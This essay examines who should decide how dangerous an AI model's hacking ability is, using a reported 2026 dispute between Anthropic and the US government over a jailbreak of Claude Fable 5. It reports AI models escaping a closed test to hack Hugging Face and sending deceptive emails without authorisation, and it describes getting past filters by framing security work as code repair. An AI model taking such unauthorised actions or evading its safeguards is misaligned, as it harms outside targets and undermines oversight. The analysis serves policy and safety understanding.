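# Who should decide how dangerous an AI model's hacking ability is when its developer and a government disagree

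## What developers and states disagree about

Some artificial intelligence models can now find weaknesses in computer systems, use them to break in, and repair them. This skill, called cyber capability, helps both those who defend networks and those who attack them, so somebody has to decide how widely to offer it. A model's developer and a government may disagree about the danger. Whose view should prevail became a practical question in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign users from its two newest models over a danger the company denied.

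These disputes are hard to follow because people use "dangerous" to make four different claims about a model and shift between them. Understanding those claims requires a few definitions.

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. One definition from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weak procedures and controls around a system. An exploit is code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability. For example, a clinic's booking website has a vulnerability if visitors can see any patient's record by changing one number in the page address. A script that tries every number and saves the records it finds is an exploit.

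Suppose a clinic's technician asks an AI model to scan the code of the clinic's website for flaws. The model finds one, and she fixes it that afternoon. A thief with a copy of the code could ask for the same scan, learn of the same flaw and use it to break in. Security specialists call such a capability dual use, and developers don't dispute this. Anthropic uses code scanning as an example, and OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, writes that the capabilities that help defenders fix weaknesses can also help criminals exploit them. The technician's and the thief's requests may be worded identically, and a developer often cannot check who is asking or whether they have permission.

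Developers therefore add safeguards. They train a model to decline some requests, limit who gets access, look for misuse after the fact, and run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when it looks harmful. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. It blocks work with little defensive value, such as ransomware. It also blocks exploit writing and similar high-risk tasks, although professional testers do them every day, until it can better restrict them to trusted customers. It means to allow much of the lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools would find anyway, but still blocks a large share of it as a safety margin. Plainly defensive work, such as fixing a known flaw, should go through.

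A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune. The company has an interest in that view, but US government specialists had written something similar well over a year earlier. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, called safeguards "often brittle" because a model that declines a harmful request will often comply once somebody rewords it. If so, finding a jailbreak in one model does not by itself distinguish that model from others.

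Uplift is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools the attacker already has. It is measured against a baseline of existing tools and models. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), relies on controlled trials in which evaluators compare a group that attempts an attack with the model to a group that attempts it without the model.

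Estimates of how dangerous a model is depend a good deal on the baseline. NIST advises developers to count existing AI models among the tools attackers already have, while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. A new model that only equals its rivals could show large uplift against the paper's baseline and none against NIST's.

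The baseline for measuring uplift also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been high, but the same discovery today would provide no uplift because every scanner detects the flaw.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a model dangerous may be making any of these claims:

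- the model has the ability to do harmful things, such as finding and exploiting flaws with little help;
- people can bypass its safeguards;
- the bypass gives attackers something they lack;
- serious harm is likely to follow.

Ability is the easiest to test, and governments have made the most progress on testing it. In December 2026 two OpenAI models completed a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute simulates the computer network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In the United States, President Trump used an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, to tell agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service,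 decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". That label describes a model's ability, so a model could receive it even if its safeguards worked perfectly.

Developers and governments test the safeguards with red teams, groups that try to bypass them. NIST recommends comparing a red team's skill, time and money with those of a real attacker, because a team with one week may miss what determined attackers would find in three months.

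Another question about uplift is which attackers get it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates uplift for different kinds of attacker. In its estimates, current AI increased the risk in nearly all the scenarios, most of all in one about phishing, and the increase did not clearly rise or fall with the attacker's skill. The estimates come from human experts and from language models that stood in for experts, not from counts of attacks, so they are better evidence of how informed people reason about uplift than of its size.

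Claims about likely harm are the broadest, because harm depends on much besides the model. NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. For an attack to cause harm, someone must want to carry it out and must complete a chain of tasks, and the model may help with only a few of them. The target must also be vulnerable. Existing tools may already suit the attacker better than the model does.

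Developers use different kinds of claims to define what is too dangerous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the thresholds that companies had published by 2025. OpenAI's "High" level was based on ability, such as whether the model could automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Amazon's threshold was based on uplift, meaning help beyond what public tools give a moderately skilled attacker. Google's required enough uplift to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google's, even if the two companies agreed on all the facts. Jackson and colleagues criticize many thresholds for relying on capability tests alone and being only weakly tied to real-world evidence.

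### An invented case

Suppose a company releases a model named Heron. A researcher finds a prompt that gets past Heron's filters and has it list six real flaws in an old file-transfer program. The company and a government agency both repeat the test and get the same six flaws. They agree that Heron can find such flaws and that the bypass works.

The company then gives the same program to three older models that anyone can use. Together they find all six flaws, so the company concludes that the bypass adds nothing. The agency's analysts disagree because the older models also raised two hundred false alarms, and an expert needed a week to pick out the real flaws, whereas Heron made four mistakes. Having to do that sorting would stop an amateur, though it would only slow down a skilled gang.

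The company and the agency also disagree about the likely harm. The company thinks an attack is unlikely because the maker of the file-transfer program released a patch months ago, and because its own records contain no use of the wording by anyone but the researcher. The agency knows, but will not tell the company, that forty town waterworks never installed the patch and that a criminal group has been asking about the program.

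The agency probably has the better argument on uplift. A count of flaws found leaves out the work of sorting them, and Anthropic's own draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives a lower score for capability gain when an expert must still separate good output from bad. By that reasoning, the older models were a weaker baseline than the company assumed. An outsider could not say who is right about harm without seeing what the agency is withholding. In the similar dispute of June 2026, Anthropic accepted that a narrow bypass existed but denied that it gave attackers anything new.

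### Disagreement in both directions

In Heron's case the state is more worried than the developer, but the developer can be the more worried party. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the public release of the company's latest model by six weeks. He argued that without better safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse the model and it was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Two months earlier Google had withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

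A developer's decision to hold back a model leads to a dispute when a government wants the model in use sooner. This could happen in the United States, where the June executive order directs officials to help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer that distrusted its own safeguards might refuse to provide its model.

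Sometimes a developer warns the government about a danger and the government acts on the warning. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays, without independent verification, an Axios report about private talks that began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, that their models were advancing far faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work. Axios also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models after reviewing them, which suggests that officials are often more cautious than developers and that the public seldom hears about it.

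A developer's alarm also deserves some scrutiny, because a high danger rating can serve the developer's aims, just as a low one can. According to Johnson, Amodei also meant the delay to nudge rival companies towards a larger halt. The danger may be real even if he did.

### The two errors and who pays for them

Whoever decides can go wrong in two ways: by leaving a dangerous model available, or by restricting a harmless one.

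When a dangerous model stays available, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital shut down by ransomware. The developer loses some of its reputation and officials have to answer for the attack, but neither automatically pays for the hospital's losses. When a government restricts a harmless model, the developer immediately loses sales and its customers lose a tool they relied on. Security flaws that defenders would have found with the model also go unfixed. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the particular break-in that a scan would have prevented.

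The public has interests on both sides of this disagreement. The executive order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that need better cyber defences, and they would also be among the likelier victims of a misused model. A rural hospital could lose access to a useful defensive tool if a model's danger is overestimated, or be attacked with the model if the danger is underestimated.

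How long a mistake lasts depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours and restore it just as quickly. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies, a problem NIST warns developers about. Wrongly leaving a model available is therefore far more serious when its weights are published. With a hosted model, whoever decides can later reverse a mistaken choice to withdraw it or to leave it available, but can't undo the harm done in the meantime.

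Developers face the same choice on a small scale every day. When Anthropic widens its safety margin, it blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

### What each side knows

NIST credits developers with the most insight into a model's design, training and basic capabilities. Developers can also see how people use their models. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks, though it describes this as a real disadvantage with customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

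Such records can reveal how attackers use AI. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic's own investigators found in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign. But a developer sees only what passes through its own systems, so it can't track an attacker who switches to a rival's model or runs a downloaded one on their own hardware.

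The state knows more than developers do about who the attackers are, what tools they have and what they are after. NIST expects government agencies to study the most sensitive risks in classified settings, and accepts that developers may lack the expertise to judge some risks because the relevant information is closely guarded. The officials who run national security, military and civilian government systems also know which ones are still open to attack, and have good reason not to publish a list. In the executive order, President Trump gave agencies 30 days to act on the defence of these systems.

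Developers' and governments' knowledge overlaps. According to Constantin, Axios reported that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and large developers track criminals and foreign spies themselves. Even so, differences in what they know help explain where they disagree. Either side can test a model's ability or repeat a jailbreak if it has access. Judging uplift requires comparing what the model can do with what attackers already have, and judging likely harm also requires knowing which targets are weak. Neither side has all of this information, and neither has to share what it has. Under the executive order, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Anthropic wrote that the government's June letter ordering it to restrict its models gave no specific details of the national security concern.

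## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been at odds for months before that letter. Earlier in 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials deny that this quarrel influenced them in June. Most of what the public knows about their reasons, and much of what it knows about Anthropic's side, comes from unnamed people, and the accounts conflict on several points.

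### Mythos before Fable

In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into a working attack without human help. The company gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 further members and, citing the Washington Post, that Anthropic later told officials about roughly 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

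Anthropic cut the company off. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said it acted without any such threat.

The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the bypass gave the administration an opportunity to issue an order that part of it already wanted. The Post relied on anonymous sources, though, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* highlights a conflict of interest that the newspaper disclosed. The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, is the executive chairman of Amazon, whose warning set off the June order, and Amazon's role looks smaller if officials were already leaning towards one.

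### The release on 9 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic figures reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the filters activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

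Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government did not object. President Trump's order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review, and agencies had until August to work out a formal process, so in June a developer had no settled way to obtain an approval it could later rely on.

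Administration officials claim that Anthropic failed to "honor" that same order. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had said publicly at launch that a jailbreak was possible.

### Amazon's warning

Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do security work that its filters should have blocked, by framing it as routine code repair. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

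That version comes from two people familiar with Amazon. Axios's sources described a more deliberate act, saying that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on a threat to national security. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a third version from Politico, in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

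Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from anything that damaged the company, so the warning is less likely to have been self-serving. It is unclear whether Jassy foresaw what officials would do with it.

Axios counted at least five companies besides Amazon that contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who did so. Neither account names the others or describes what they had found. The administration may therefore have had evidence beyond Amazon's report, or the other companies may have repeated the same finding.

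### The calls of 12 June

The two sides disagree about when they began talking. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning.

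The accounts also differ on what the government wanted. In Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction, officials told Anthropic to fix the bypass or remove the models. The Anthropic source remembered only a demand to remove them. The difference may have mattered little, because the deadline was 90 minutes. Anthropic later trained a filter against the technique but did not announce it until 30 June.

Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarises Politico's account of the several calls that followed. Amodei represented Anthropic in calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, among others. He argued that the bypass was narrow, but the officials were not persuaded because they thought Amazon's findings were sufficient proof of a security problem. According to Politico, Bessent told Amodei directly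 that he was making a bad decision. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Accounts conflict over whether Anthropic refused to act. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports a 13 June post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who had previously led the administration's AI policy. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei declined. He presented this as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand. An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic, also unnamed, denied that the company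 had refused to resolve the issue.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Nobody disputes that Amodei played down the bypass, or that the models stayed online past the deadline. Anthropic argued in a statement that evening that such a finding did not justify a recall. The company therefore very probably did decline to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Whether it also refused to fix the bypass is much less certain, and the evidence on both sides is anonymous or second-hand. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the response more carefully than either party does, saying that Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access".

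### The letter and the shutdown

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. It required the company to get a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat handing technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. (Lawyers dispute whether these rules reach a model that people use over the internet.)

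American citizens were still formally allowed to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10pm, three days after launch, it had switched both models off for everyone. According to the Anthropic source, the government had asked for the same thing at 1pm. Older Claude models kept running. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work stopped partway through and that companies switched quickly to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. In Britain, the MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

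Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, states that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that he cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named the users he feared but not the facts behind his fear. That would also fit Anthropic's complaint that it received no specific details.

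*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports another possible motive. A single unnamed person said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it got in or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak.

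Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described the worry as being about partners too closely linked to China, and connected it to the South Korean telecommunications company. If that was the whole worry, the suspicion concerned a company that Anthropic had let in and then removed, which is a much weaker claim than a Chinese break-in. Anthropic's reply would then have been accurate but incomplete, since officials had raised that company with it some weeks before.

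### What Anthropic saw and what the bypass reached

Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a potential jailbreak, but in the same statement it described reviewing a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed lay behind the order. If Amazon had already gone to Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan write, that would explain where the report came from. Anthropic can't claim that it knew nothing of the bypass, but it can fairly complain that officials never set out their own case in writing, so it had to guess which evidence it was answering.

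Anthropic first said that the bypass turned up a small number of minor vulnerabilities, all simple and already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw, which is work the model is supposed to block. The company still called the behaviour routine defensive work that exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, and it reported that weaker models could reproduce all of it.

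People on the government's side described the same finding as far more serious. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached portions of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Sacks argued that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

Much of this disagreement arose because Anthropic looked at what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, while the administration looked at what the filters still blocked. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, any gap in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming, even if the first person to exploit it gets very little.

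Anthropic has the stronger argument about this particular bypass, since no public evidence shows that it reached anything dangerous. The administration's worry about the next bypass is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself thinks somebody will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually, and it relies on monitoring to catch whoever uses it.

### Who reviewed the evidence

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wrote the fullest public review after Anthropic privately sent her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they openly asked for a security review, but did the work when they framed the task as repair. They then needed several manual steps to turn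 its output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need to make such requests. She thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse at defence.

Her description of the scripts sounds milder than Anthropic's later admission about exploit code. She and Anthropic may be describing the same output, since a script that tests a patch often tries to trigger the original flaw.

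The administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", Axios reported, and praise from Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency whom Trump had fired, did not help her standing. Her politics have no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly, and she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Better reasons for caution are that Anthropic chose her and that she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work, so she came to the question with a settled view of such controls. She also believed that she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. If she was right, no other outside expert could check her reading.

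CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards both before and after Anthropic changed them. Its researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. This would be a notable concession, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but the public learned of it from Anthropic, which benefits from the claim. Shortly after the June executive order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A high opinion of the safeguards overall also does not establish how dangerous Amazon's bypass was.

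The NSA's opinion is known only through unnamed sources. On 27 June Axios reported that other agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but that the NSA and the Pentagon had yet to agree. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time. If the Post was right that the NSA had wanted export controls before anyone reported a bypass, the NSA was helping to decide whether to lift a restriction it had asked for. The agencies' disagreement also shows that the government did not have a single view of the danger for Anthropic to answer.

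### The return of the models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to negotiate, and on Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, with Cairncross present. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The press reported that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model. Dozens of security professionals had also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal, including a joint method for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger.

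Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these trusted partners. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so the decision must have depended heavily on who would use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak concerns, and that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved users "at any time". Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved partners, at the government's request.

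The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, according to Anthropic's figures, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could stop the technique, but she was right that doing so would hinder defenders. The extent of this is hard to judge because Anthropic did not give a percentage for the harmless requests blocked.

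### What the settlement decided

Lutnick attached conditions, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

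Anthropic's own list of commitments is more detailed. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the government earlier access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the official testers. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It offered computing power for government research and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic acknowledged that it was already doing some of this work, so the order led to fewer new commitments than the list suggests.

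Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the return of both models largely restored the situation from before the order. The two sides had not agreed on whether the bypass was dangerous, and with the new filter in place they did not need to. Anthropic still maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine work, and Lutnick could point to the new safeguards and commitments without conceding that the controls had been a mistake.

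The published terms don't specify how dangerous a bypass must be before the government may act, what evidence officials must show the developer, how long the developer has to respond, or who would hear an objection. On 12 June, Anthropic had asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it was still asking at the end of the month. If Amazon's researchers had found another bypass on 2 July, Lutnick could have restricted Fable 5 again the same day, and Anthropic would have had no more right to see his reasons than it had in June.

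## The case for letting the state decide

Defenders of the June action think Lutnick should have the power to restrict a model again at short notice. David Sacks made their case most fully in his post of 13 June, and White House officials, mostly unnamed, added to it in the press. They argue that a dangerous model can hurt people who never agreed to the risk, that the government knows more than a developer about likely attackers, and that a developer makes money when people believe its model is safe. Anthropic had also promoted Mythos as something close to a weapon, so they think it shouldn't have played down a bypass. They add that a company can switch a model back on after a false alarm, while an attack can't be undone.

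### Harm to outsiders

Herrera and Nolan report that Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos largely because attacks using the model could threaten the global financial system. Bank customers have no say in when Anthropic releases a model and can't vote out its board for a bad decision, but they can vote out an administration. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), thinks Anthropic's leaders believe that they alone should have the final say over AI. In his view, people who call Mythos too weak to justify the order are missing the point, because some later model will be strong enough.

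In July, this argument gained better evidence than the bypass when OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a closed test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face traced 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July to the two models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Anthropic later confirmed three break-ins by its own models.

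But governments can hurt outsiders too. Also in July, Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body, tested two models with internet access and with key safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

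Harm to outsiders is a good reason not to let the developer decide alone, but it leaves open which public body should decide. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced AI and objects to having that work "buried inside the national security apparatus".

### Secret intelligence

Officials may have intelligence that they can't share with a company without exposing a source. Defenders of executive discretion conclude that the company should defer to the government, since it can't weigh intelligence it has never seen. In June the White House reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and Anthropic says officials never mentioned this while discussing the bypass.

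But secrecy also makes a mistaken suspicion harder to correct. If officials were really worried about the South Korean telecommunications company, as later reporting suggested, Anthropic might have been able to show them what the company had done with the model.

Officials can learn from secret intelligence who wants to attack and which targets are weak. But anyone with access to both models can test whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws as a jailbroken Fable 5. Officials therefore have a strong claim to deference about likely harm and a much weaker one about what other public models can do.

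### The developer's interest

Albergotti reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The company had a lot of money at stake, having recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed paperwork to sell shares to the public.

Developers can also profit from a high danger rating, because it makes a model sound powerful. A commentator named Horowitz, quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, thinks the leading companies raise alarms for good reasons but also have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". He thinks this strengthens the case for the government being able to test models itself. His argument is better than Sacks's because it doesn't require guessing which way a company's interests will bias it.

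The government has its own interests. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which Anthropic was suing in June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration has a long history of using federal power against its enemies and so deserves little benefit of the doubt. But even this paper concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

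Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon quarrel. He wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and, according to Tom's Hardware, wanted to lift the restriction once the company had fixed the bypass. The Commerce Department lifted it within three weeks, which fits his account better than a plan to ruin the company, though the administration could still have wanted to punish Anthropic.

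### Calling a model a weapon

Sacks also wrote that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, and that Anthropic itself had promoted the idea of Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation. If the guardrails fail, he argued, people who should not have Mythos get its abilities, so Anthropic had a duty to repair any weakness, "big or small".

This is a fair challenge. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because it considered the model too dangerous, and it gave Fable 5's safeguards as the reason this version was different. It therefore had to take responsibility for a hole in those safeguards.

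However, a bypass of the safeguards may unlock only the fairly harmless work that Anthropic blocks as a safety margin. The company warned that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely.

Officials had an answer to this. One told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, so that it could make sure the government's defences were ready. A strict rule that covered only one or two exceptional models would not halt the industry. But this answer soon stopped being convincing, because within two weeks officials had decided that OpenAI's next model was in the same class.

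Sacks argues persuasively that Anthropic had to fix the bypass, but he does much less to show that it had to withdraw the model within 90 minutes. Whether it had to act that quickly depends on how much damage a few days' delay could do.

### Acting before it is too late

Officials rarely have proof of an attack before it happens. If they wait for proof, the damage may be permanent, but they can later lift a needless restriction on a hosted model. On this reasoning, the government should restrict the model first and argue about the evidence afterwards. Sacks called the order a reluctant response to Anthropic's refusal of "a reasonable safety request" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

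Some security specialists doubt that the restriction would have prevented much. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". He thinks people will eventually find the flaws even without AI, only more slowly, and that the government should focus on making systems harder to attack.

Slower discovery of flaws can still help if defenders use the time. Trump's executive order of 2 June told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. A restriction lasting a few weeks makes sense if it lets defenders get ahead of attackers, but less sense if it also takes away their best tool for finding flaws, as the June restriction did.

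The argument from irreversible harm is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies once they are downloaded. The administration's review leaves these models out.

### What the executive order set up

Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave three departments 60 days to build a system for reviewing advanced models. They were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department only had to be consulted, through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, the government's AI testing body.

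One of the departments' two main tasks was to develop the classified benchmark of cyber capability and set its threshold. Before deciding that a model is a "covered frontier model", the director of the NSA consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others, but the order gives them no veto.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though many press accounts say they end when the public gets it. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government's access could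 begin as early as 2 August.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version.

The order states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Ten days later Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence, which the Center for American Progress calls a stark contradiction. The licence requirement contradicts the spirit of the order more clearly than its wording, because the disclaimer applies only to that section, another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law, and Lutnick relied on export controls, not on the order.

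Developers who take part get few guarantees. The order calls for protection of their confidential information but states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. It sets out no way to contest a designation and doesn't specify what happens if a developer releases a covered model against official advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could also attract attackers.

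### The unpublished framework

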